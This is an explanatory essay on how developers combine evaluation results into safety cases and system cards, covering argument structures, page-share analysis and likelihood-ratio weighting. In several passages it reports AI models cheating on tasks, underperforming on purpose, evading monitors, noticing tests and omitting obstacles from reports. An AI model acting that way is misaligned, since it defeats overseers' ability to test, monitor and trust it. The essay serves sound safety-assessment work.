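# How Evaluation Results Are Combined in AI Safety Cases and System Cards

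## Safety cases, system cards and safety frameworks

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a system card, which some developers call a model card. In this document, the developer reports its tests of the model, the risks it sees and the safeguards it has added. The tests vary widely. One may measure how well the model breaks into a practice computer, another how often it misleads its user, and another whether it keeps refusing when someone tries hard to get around its refusals. The developer draws a conclusion about safety from these tests, but it is often hard to tell how much of the evidence supports that conclusion.

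A conclusion of this sort is a safety claim, which states that a system is safe enough in a specified respect, for a specified use and period. For example, a developer might claim that "over the next year, this model will not give amateurs serious help with cyberattacks through our website." "This model is safe" hardly qualifies because it doesn't specify the danger, the users or the period.

A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the dangers it tests for and commits to certain steps at each level of danger. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a given setting. A framework covers all of a developer's advanced models, while a system card or safety case covers a single system.

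### How the documents connect

The framework sets out the question, the evaluations supply results, and the system card or safety case presents the conclusion. For cyberattacks, a developer might decide in its framework that any model able to turn an amateur into a competent attacker needs extra protections before release. That level is a threshold, meaning a score or finding, ideally fixed in advance, at which the developer's conclusion changes. When a new model is ready, testers evaluate it to see whether the results reach the threshold. The developer then publishes its conclusion in the system card or argues for it in more detail in a safety case.

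Following a safety framework doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, because the framework's thresholds may be set wrongly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that a developer must justify its framework as well as show that it was followed. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.) To do so, the developer must explain why a model that stays below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy in the way the company has chosen.

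### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope.

The objective defines "safe enough". For a hypothetical model, they set unacceptable risk at a chance of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They do not expect early safety cases to be this precise, and suggest that developers will start with verbal objectives or with proxies such as capability thresholds. Whatever its form, the objective has to concern outcomes. "We tested the system with state-of-the-art techniques" does not qualify, because it describes a process and could be true of a dangerous system.

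The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, including the model version, its safeguards, who has access, and the time period. In the same imaginary example, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. If actual improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

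Evidence can be almost any observable fact that supports a claim, including test results, expert surveys, mathematical proofs and the company's written plans for handling an incident.

The remaining part, the argument, is the easiest to leave out. In it, the developer breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and ties each claim to evidence. According to Buhl and colleagues, the argument must "explain the relevance and sufficiency of the available evidence". A model's score on a school mathematics test may be accurate but irrelevant to whether the model can help with a cyberattack. Ten failures at hacking exercises are relevant, but hardly sufficient if the testers gave the model one attempt at each and no tools. The burden of proof lies with the developer, since a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

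### Claims, arguments and evidence in a small example

Safety engineers often lay out such reasoning in a notation called claims, arguments, evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim.

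*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the notation to hacking. The template is an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm, which is called an inability argument. The top of the template, paraphrased, is as follows.

- Claim 1.1: if the developer deploys the model, the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Argument: every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, so it is enough to deal with each.
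    - Claim 2.1: the model poses no such risk through conventional attacks, which resemble attacks already known.
    - Claim 2.2: the model poses no such risk through novel attacks, which resemble nothing seen before.

The argument in the middle depends on a side-claim that the two categories leave nothing out. That is true by definition here, but most divisions are harder to defend. One level up, a full safety case would divide all the system's risks into cyber risk, risk from biological and other weapons, risk of losing control of the system, and so on. Goemans and colleagues point out that the developer would then have to show that the list includes every major danger and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

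The two sub-claims need different evidence. For conventional attacks, the developer first describes specific ways harm could occur. One of the template's examples is a technical amateur who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Testers can't try this on a real power station, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. They then use the model's score as a proxy for its real-world ability.

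That swap depends on three further claims. The first is that the exercises have construct validity, meaning they measure what their makers say they measure. The second is that the result transfers, meaning it holds in real use. The third is that the testers did enough elicitation, which is the effort to get a model's best performance, for example with tools, repeated attempts or extra training. If any of these claims is false, a dangerous model may still get a low score.

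No comparable test exists for novel attacks, because nobody knows in advance what to test for. The template relies instead on evidence that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack after release, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can take the model offline quickly. Running more capture-the-flag exercises would not change how well Claim 2.2 is supported.

The template also lists defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step in a safety argument if they held. One is that a new kind of attack might do its damage faster than anyone monitoring could respond. Another is that the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product from the market, whatever it has promised in its emergency plan. Goemans and colleagues leave the answers to whoever writes a real safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work in safety engineering, object in *Clear, Compelling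 Arguments* (2026) that Claim 2.2 rests directly on evidence, without an argument explaining why that evidence supports it.

### Kinds of test and kinds of argument

A capability evaluation, such as a capture-the-flag exercise, tests what a model can do. If the ability could cause severe harm, the test is usually called a dangerous-capability evaluation. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it is free to act in several ways. For example, testers might set a programming task that the model cannot finish honestly, leave open a way to fake success, and count how often it cheats. A safeguard evaluation tests whether protections such as refusals and filters work, including under attack. For example, a team might spend a week trying to trick the model into giving instructions that it should refuse to give.

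One kind of evaluation result is not a substitute for another. A model that never cheats in tests may still be able to cheat, and a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it. If testers count that refusal as a failure in a capability evaluation, they will underestimate the model's capabilities.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) similarly sorts arguments for safety by how much dangerous ability the developer concedes the model has. In an inability argument, such as the cyber template, the developer concedes none. In an argument from safeguards, which the paper calls control, the developer admits that the model could do harm if left unrestricted but claims that safeguards prevent it. The paper's example is a model that could develop a weapon of mass destruction if it had free access to the internet, but monitoring systems prevent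 it.

An argument from trustworthiness goes further. Here the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe and claims that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended: it follows its developer's rules, for instance, across a wide variety of tested situations. This is harder to establish. Users may collectively put more effort into breaking the model than the testers did, and some inputs that trigger terrible behaviour may be so rare that no test includes them. (Clymer and colleagues add a fourth kind, deference to the judgement of credible AI advisers, for systems much more powerful than those of 2024.)

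Safety conclusions tend to need several kinds of evaluation result at once, though capability evaluations roughly correspond to inability arguments, safeguard evaluations to safeguard arguments, and propensity evaluations to trustworthiness arguments. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer arguing from safeguards has to show that neither the users nor the model can evade them, which is itself a claim of inability. Similarly, the British government's AI Security Institute says in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that a developer relying on safeguards against malicious users must still show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

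### Where the documents came from

Safety cases are much older than modern AI. Feakins and colleagues trace their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act, under which operators of nuclear sites hold their licences, dates from the same year. In its guidance, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) cites a licence condition that requires operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

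Accidents did much to spread the use of safety cases. After an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry led Britain to require safety cases offshore. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces this history across six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. The regulator sets a goal and the operator has to demonstrate that it has met it, whereas older rules prescribed detailed technical requirements. This suits industries whose technology changes faster than rules can. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

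Model cards come from machine learning, and their original purpose was disclosure. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers release a short document with each trained model, giving its intended uses and its performance across different groups of people and conditions. The document did not need to argue that the model was safe. Developers of large general-purpose models later adopted the format and added tests for severe dangers.

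The two traditions came together in 2024. Clymer and colleagues published their classification of arguments in March. In August, the AI Security Institute announced in *Safety cases at AISI* a research programme on safety cases for models more advanced than those of the time. It explained that arguments from capability evaluations were enough for existing models because they lacked the abilities needed for dangers such as an irreversible loss of human control. This reasoning no longer applies once a model has those abilities.

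By then, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, and Buhl and colleagues counted four that had done so. Google DeepMind proposed in its framework to use safety cases for future systems, and Anthropic said safety-case methods had inspired a revision of its framework. In February 2025, the AI Security Institute then published papers on how safety cases could help developers carry out the plans in their frameworks.

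The method is hard to apply to AI, however. As Lee and colleagues explain, traditional engineers build to a precise specification, and their systems produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Developers of AI models find out what a model can do after they have trained it. They have no design to argue from, so they depend heavily on tests.

### Results without an argument

A system card has the form of a disclosure document, but its readers often want what a safety case provides. Buhl and colleagues think that system cards "arguably already make inability arguments", and the AI Security Institute calls inability the implicit argument whenever anyone uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. But an unwritten argument is hard to check. This problem occurs in other industries too. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017)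 passed on an engineer's warning about safety cases that offer "a parade of detail" and no compelling argument.

Suppose a system card lists fifty results and concludes that the model is safe to release. That conclusion may depend on only a few of the results, so that the developer would release the model even if all the others had come out the other way. Unless the developer explains how the results support the conclusion, readers cannot tell which ones it depends on and may mistake a long list for a strong case. Gaps in the evidence are just as hard to spot. If the conclusion covers every kind of cyberattack but the cyber results concern only conventional ones, the list alone will not show that the claim about novel attacks has no support.

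## What developers put in a system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card on 22 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with one on 17 November. Anthropic also published a newer card than the one for Opus 5.5, covering the models it launched on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The two Anthropic cards are organized in much the same way.

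### The Opus 5.5 card

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 presents the results by group. It makes a claim about danger for some groups, but for others it only compares the model with an earlier one.

The summary starts with the tests that Anthropic runs under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2). Its safety argument for known weapons therefore relies on safeguards added before release, while its argument for novel weapons relies on the model's inability to help people make them.

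The RSP tests also cover AI research. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting" for Anthropic's own scientists and engineers, and that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. The last RSP claim is that there is a "low" risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. The card does not include the full argument for this claim, and refers readers to a separate Risk Report from August 2026.

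Cyber results come next, and they too lead to claims about danger. Anthropic sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. It also says that the model's safeguards are about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier model, and that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. (A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or staging a request that gets past a model's protections.)

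The rest of the summary is mostly comparisons. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on requests that break Anthropic's usage policy, on user wellbeing and on bias. It gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often, mainly when the subject was illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic does not say in the summary how low any of these scores could fall before it would withhold the model.

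The results are similar for agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools and works by itself. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards in the versions customers use. Of all the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate security tasks but also refused malicious requests least often. It was at least as good as Opus 5 at resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read.

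Anthropic also ran an automated behavioural audit, a propensity evaluation that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios to check for misconduct. According to Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), no earlier model had scored better, so the stated result is again a ranking.

For the claim about AI research, Anthropic adds that external testing gave consistent findings. The card includes a summary by METR (2026), a group that evaluates advanced models, of its own work. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to test its capabilities. It wanted to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR notes that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's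 alignment. Its evidence therefore bears on whether research has sped up dramatically, but it doesn't confirm that Opus 5.5 is under Anthropic's own limit and has no bearing on the claim that misalignment risk is low.

### How many pages each group takes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the Opus 5.5 card, shows how much space each group gets. (Fable and Mythos are one model with stricter and looser safeguards.) Results fill 192 pages, between 13 pages of front matter and an appendix that starts on page 206. The shares below are out of those 192 pages.

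| Group | Examples of what it covers | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP evaluations | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research, misalignment risk | 31 | 16% |
| Cyber | Exploiting software flaws, strength of safeguards | 14 | 7% |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | 18 | 9% |
| Agentic safety | Malicious use of agents, prompt injection | 13 | 7% |
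| Alignment | Behavioural audit, honesty, ability to evade monitoring | 49 | 26% |
| Model welfare | Interviews with the model, its preferences | 27 | 14% |
| General capabilities | Coding, office work, law, languages, life sciences | 40 | 21% |

Most of the dangerous-capability evaluations are in the RSP and cyber groups, which together take up 45 pages, less than a quarter of the total. General capabilities and model welfare take up 67 pages, more than a third. Model welfare concerns the model's possible interests. For example, Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances and tracked how often it expressed distress. In the summary, Anthropic draws no conclusion about danger to people from either the general capabilities or the model welfare group.

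The length of a section is a poor guide to how much its results matter. The alignment tests fill 49 pages, while the update on catastrophic misalignment risk, which belongs to the RSP group, fills less than three. Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low" for this model. In the summary, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and cites no alignment score.

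Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range that the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation, but it did not change the card's conclusion. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it can't distinguish between strong models) and its targets were simulated people. Both doubts are reasonable, but the second would also apply to a low score, and it is hard to see what score would have settled the matter.

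### The GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives the assessment against these levels straight after the overview and some notes on training and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the conclusions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a long review of the card. Astra and Sol both meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Astra, unlike Sol, also meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, and is the first model OpenAI has released externally to do so.

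None of these is a claim that the models are safe. OpenAI concedes the dangerous capabilities, so its case has to depend on safeguards, and it says it has applied its "strongest safeguards yet". That phrase compares the new safeguards with OpenAI's older ones, but to claim safety, OpenAI would have to state how much risk remains with the new ones in place.

For biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement, OpenAI lists the capability evaluations it used to assess a given level separately from "additional informational assessments". A reader can therefore follow how OpenAI arrived at the level without reading the informational ones.

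The labels alone don't show what score would have changed the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises the same problem with Anthropic's newest card. He agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the CB-2 level for novel weapons, but asks what higher score would have triggered it. In one exercise, expert teams wrote reports with the model's help. No report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and readers cannot tell whether a 4 or a 7 would have been enough.

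The rest of the GPT-6.2 card covers three further groups:

- **Safeguards.** This group includes resistance to jailbreaks, security controls, and protection against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's answers. Protection against distillation serves OpenAI's business as well as public safety.
- **Model safety and behaviour.** In its cards for other GPT-6 models, OpenAI reports how the models handle harmful requests, health questions and factual errors.
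- **Alignment and monitorability.** Monitorability is how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour, for instance by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

The main findings that Mowshowitz lists for the alignment and monitorability group are also comparisons. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, the previous flagship, on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests and showed more signs of noticing that it was being tested.

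In the card for OpenAI's previous flagship, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the framework assessment of severe dangers comes last, starting on page 71. About four-fifths of the 64 pages of results before it cover alignment (23 pages) and monitorability (28). The rest cover handling of harmful requests (6), jailbreaks and prompt injection (4), and health and factual errors (3 combined). By November, OpenAI had moved the framework assessment to the front, where its main conclusions are much easier to find.

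### How other developers compare

Few developers publish this much. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards and supporting pages, about 476,000 words in all. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, but the total comes to less than 22,000 words per card, so some of the other cards must be far shorter. Anthropic's were the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the project's online index, lists OpenAI's longest, the GPT-6 Astra card, at 28,000 words, a little below the average for system cards in the collection.

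The index covers nine developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 all came out in the same week, so anyone choosing among them had four sets of evidence to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that such sets have little in common. Some cards in their collection consist largely of capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety tests or release decisions. The number of quantitative tests reported ranges from a handful to dozens. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no extensive card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6 in August 2026.

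Google's and Anthropic's system cards already differed sharply in November 2025. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, which he described as a brief overview of tests. His main complaint was that Google often named a test but withheld the result, though he found several cases of this in Anthropic's card too. By September 2026, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 had passed 200 pages. In his review *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz also called OpenAI's cards "stingy" next to Anthropic's "giant doorstops".

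A short system card can omit all the evidence for a claim, leaving readers unable to check it from the card. But a longer card doesn't necessarily make a better case, since ten pages could be enough to support a narrow inability argument.

### Why unrelated results get in

Different readers want different things from a system card. Customers want to know how well the model works. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* gives buyers scores for robotics, chart reading and office work, and refers them to the system card for details of the methods. Researchers want to check the numbers. Within days of publishing its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, and corrected its account of which puzzles it had trained on. Such corrections matter to anyone comparing benchmark scores but have little bearing on whether the model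 is safe.

System cards are also written for regulators. In the introduction to the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it has a compliance framework for regimes such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It also names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area. In the same few pages, it describes how its web crawler treats sites that refuse access and its standards for the contract workers who help test its models. None of these items is about what the model might do, though each has a reason to be included.

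Journalists and the public mostly see the launch announcement, where safety is one topic among many. The headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* include professional work, coding style, cybersecurity, "Safety and alignment", and pricing, in that order.

Much of the rest of a card is there out of habit. Between the GPT-6 Astra card in September and the GPT-6.2 card in November, OpenAI published two shorter documents for other models in the family, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both use nearly the same headings as the September card, from harmful requests and jailbreaks to health, factual errors and obedience to warnings. Once a developer has built a test, running it on the next model usually takes little effort. Dropping it would interrupt the series of results, and outsiders might wonder whether the new model had done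 badly.

Developers also include results to protect themselves. If a model later harms someone, its developer will want to show that it tested for that harm. Mowshowitz skips much of each card because many results "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but are exactly what anyone would expect.

Finally, developers include some results because they promised to. Under the RSP, Anthropic commits to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish what it finds. This commitment explains the 31 pages of RSP evaluations in the Fable 5.1 card, but not the 40 pages of general benchmarks.

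### What general scores are good for

There is still a fair case for reporting those benchmarks, because they let readers compare models, including models from different developers, which a company's private safety tests rarely allow. The comparison is rougher than it looks in the tables. Campsie and colleagues point out that two developers may run the same benchmark with different tools, subsets of tasks or amounts of computation, and that on several familiar benchmarks the top models now score so close to the maximum that small gaps mean little. Even a rough comparison helps someone decide which new model needs a closer look.

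Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.5* that general ability is also directly relevant to danger. Developers can write tests only for dangers they have thought of. If a new model makes a large jump in programming, science and long projects all at once, it may have gained a harmful ability that no test covers, and the jump is a reason to look for one. A reader who saw only the dangerous-capability results would not know about the jump.

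Useful abilities can also be closely related to dangerous ones. In the RSP section of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic uses RNA sequence design as evidence about novel biological weapons. Almost 180 pages later, in the section on general capabilities, it reports protein design and organic chemistry as scientific strengths. Someone assessing biological risk would want to see all of these results.

Developers sometimes make general ability an explicit step in the safety argument. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives roughly this argument: Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company has already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 shows no new worrying alignment properties. The comparison of overall ability matters because Anthropic could not have relied on the earlier assessment if Opus 5 had been much more capable than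 Fable 5.

This kind of argument saves work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new model. To check the argument, a reader needs to know which benchmarks support the claim that the new model is "not more capable overall", and whether they measure the abilities relevant to the danger in question. A model could match its predecessor on average but be much better at hacking.

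### When a mixed card becomes misleading

Including many unrelated results in a system card is harmless if readers interpret each one separately, but summarising them together as evidence that the model is "safe" is misleading.

The summaries inside the cards mostly avoid this. Anthropic gives a separate conclusion for each area and reports unflattering results, such as the low refusal rate for malicious requests to agents. OpenAI admits in its GPT-6.2 overview that it found regressions in jailbreak resistance and had to adjust what the models refuse. In the overview of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also promises to explain what readers can infer from the alignment results about behaviour beyond the tests, and the limits of those results.

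Launch pages leave out even more. Anthropic's page for Opus 5.5 has a short paragraph near the top headed "Safety". It covers the model's record score on the behavioural audit, its greater reluctance to take actions that are hard to reverse, and its better resistance to prompt injection, and it mentions that the alignment testing has limits. The paragraph describes how the model tends to behave, but omits the finding that the model can help people make known biological or chemical weapons, which means that much of the safety case depends on safeguards. A customer could easily mistake the paragraph for an assessment of the model's overall safety.

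On the same page, Anthropic mentions that METR and another outside evaluator tested the model before release, then gives the result of its own alignment audit in the next sentence. Both statements are true, but a reader could conclude that METR had vouched for the model's alignment, which METR expressly did not assess.

In its overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". The evidence is that, compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, it better handled difficult requests from real use and from human testers trying to provoke it, while refusing fewer harmless requests. That is a real improvement in how the model responds to users. But OpenAI also reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so overseers have a harder time detecting misbehaviour. Anyone who wanted to call the model safer overall would have to explain why better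 responses to users make up for weaker monitoring, which more refusal tests could not show.

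## When a test result supports a safety claim

To support a safety claim with a test score, a developer has to connect how one model did on one test to what will happen when many people use that model in the world. This means showing that the test measures the property in the claim, that the score accurately reflects what the model does on the test, and that the finding holds in real use.

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help a novice build a weapon. The developer's testers write a test in which the model must talk an untrained person through the sort of hands-on problem that stops beginners, using harmless stand-in materials. The model gets a low score.

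### Three steps from the score to the claim

The test has construct validity if doing well on it takes the same ability as helping a novice. A quiz on textbook facts might not have it. If beginners mostly fail because something goes wrong and they can't tell why, a model could know every fact in the quiz and still be no help to them. (Researchers can also compare scores across many models to see whether a benchmark mostly measures general ability.)

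Accurate data can still fail to support the claim drawn from it. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and had counts of the bullet holes in planes that came back damaged. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines had 1.11. The higher count didn't support armouring the fuselage, because it came only from planes that had been hit there and still got home. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the areas with fewer holes, such as the engines.

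Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to write down two claims for each piece of evidence, one about "something measured" and one about "something useful". For the planes, the measured claim is about damage and the useful claim is about survival, and writing both down makes the gap between them easy to see. For the invented model, the measured claim is "scored low on the practical test" and the useful claim is "cannot help a novice".

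Even a valid test can produce a misleading score. The testers may have done too little elicitation, for example by allowing one attempt where a determined user would make fifty. They may have counted refusals as failures, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. An average can also hide the result that matters, since a model that solves 10% of the tasks overall might solve every task of the most dangerous kind. Goemans and colleagues list misleading averages among the defeaters in their cyber template. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) offers developers a checklist of further doubts. In one example, a developer learns that similar test methods have under-elicited an ability before, and becomes less confident in its own methods.

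Transfer fails when real use differs from the test in a way that affects the result. Users may have more time than the testers, better tools, or their own data for further training. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, treat transfer as an assumption that the developer has to state. In their example, engineers test the software of a protection system, which has to respond correctly whenever something goes wrong at a plant. The tests support a claim about reliability only if they are "truly representative" of the demands the system will meet in operation. Engineers can often estimate those demands, but estimating them is much harder for a general-purpose model whose users decide what to ask. A high score can also overstate the danger, because a model that does well in a tidy exercise may be little use to a beginner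 in a real workshop.

### The weight of a result

When one of these steps fails, a dangerous model can easily get a low score. This suggests a way to measure support, which is to compare how probable the result is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

P(e | c) / P(e | not c)

Here c is the claim, e is the evidence, and P(e | c) is the probability of seeing e given that c is true. A result supports the claim if its ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1.

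The mathematician I. J. Good used the logarithm of this ratio as his measure of the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(e | c) / P(e | not c)]

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the idea to Good's and Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. The logarithm makes the weight positive for supporting evidence, negative for contrary evidence and zero for irrelevant evidence. It also lets assessors add weights instead of multiplying ratios.

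The likelihood ratio also determines how far an assessor should change their mind. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a result are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Strong evidence doesn't always make a claim probable. Halpern and Pucella (2003), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, imagine a coin that is either fair or double-headed and lands heads twenty times in a row. A double-headed coin is certain to do this, while a fair one has about a one-in-a-million chance, so the likelihood ratio is about a million. We can calculate that ratio without knowing how common double-headed coins are, but we can't calculate the probability that this coin is double-headed without knowing it. If the coin came from a barrel containing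 a billion fair coins and one double-headed coin, that probability is still only about one in a thousand.

The opposite mistake is to credit a test with confidence that was already there. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby give an example using probabilities they admit were "plucked from the air". The software is 98.5% likely to be correct before testing and 99.5% likely to be correct once it has passed. Because the method for judging the test outcomes is unreliable, faulty software would pass a third of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3. If the engineers first check that the specification is testable, faulty software passes only 13% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

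A result can even fit a claim and still be evidence against it. Good imagined two worlds, each with a million birds that are not ravens. One also has 100 ravens, all black, while the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. If someone in one of these worlds picks a bird at random, they are about ten times as likely to get a black raven in the world with the white raven. Picking a black raven is therefore evidence against the claim that all ravens are black.

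### Four results for one claim

Suppose the assessors of the invented model begin undecided, assigning a probability of 0.5 to the claim that it cannot meaningfully help a novice. They judge that a model without this ability would score this low on the practical test 80% of the time, and that a model with the ability would do so 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds of the claim from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, and its probability from 0.5 to 0.80.

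Doubts about validity, elicitation and transfer affect these two estimates. If the testers gave the model one attempt and no tools, a dangerous model might score low 60% of the time and a harmless one 90%. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the same low score would raise the probability only to 0.60.

The developer next reports a high score on a mathematics competition. The assessors think this score is equally likely whether or not the model can help a novice, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.80.

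Then the testers run a near-copy of the practical test with reworded questions, and the model scores low again. Whatever caused the earlier low score, whether a real lack of ability or a badly written prompt, is probably still present, so the assessors have to estimate how likely another low score is given the first. They settle on 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.12, which raises the probability only to 0.82. If they had treated the second result as independent evidence, they would have multiplied the odds by 4 again and arrived at 0.94.

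Finally, the model scores high on expert-level biology questions. The assessors judge that a model that can help a novice would score this well 90% of the time, and one that can't would do so 50% of the time. The ratio of the second figure to the first is about 0.56, so the probability that the model can't help a novice falls to 0.71.

| Result | Chance if claim is true | Chance if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Weight (log base 2) | Probability of claim afterwards |
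|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | | 0.50 |
| Low score, practical test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| High score, mathematics | same | same | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Low score, near-copy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| High score, expert biology | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | −0.85 | 0.71 |

The weights add up to 1.31, which is less than the weight of the practical test alone. The mathematics score is irrelevant to the claim, the near-copy is largely redundant, and the biology score counts against the claim. A system card could still present all four results as good news, with two high scores in difficult subjects and two reassuring results on a dangerous one.

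The biology test was still useful, because it could have moved the assessors a long way in either direction. If the model had scored badly, the probability would have risen to about 0.96. A developer who left out the result because they disliked it would be claiming 0.82 when their own evidence supports 0.71. The near-copy was also useful, because a high score on it would have cast doubt on the original result and cut the probability from 0.80 to 0.57. A mathematics score that was equally likely whether or not the safety claim was true could not have changed the probability.

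In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby derive a general rule for redundancy. Once an assessor has seen one result, e1, a further result, e2, multiplies the probability of the claim by

P(e2 | c and e1) / P(e2 | e1)

For the near-copy, the multiplier is 0.95 divided by 0.93, or about 1.02. The assessors were already 93% sure of another low score, so they learned little when they got one. The multiplier is largest when the new result would be surprising given only the earlier evidence, but expected if the claim is also true. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should look for evidence of a different kind. For example, a team whose software has passed many tests would learn more from static analysis, which examines the code without running it, than from another batch of tests.

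### Weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0

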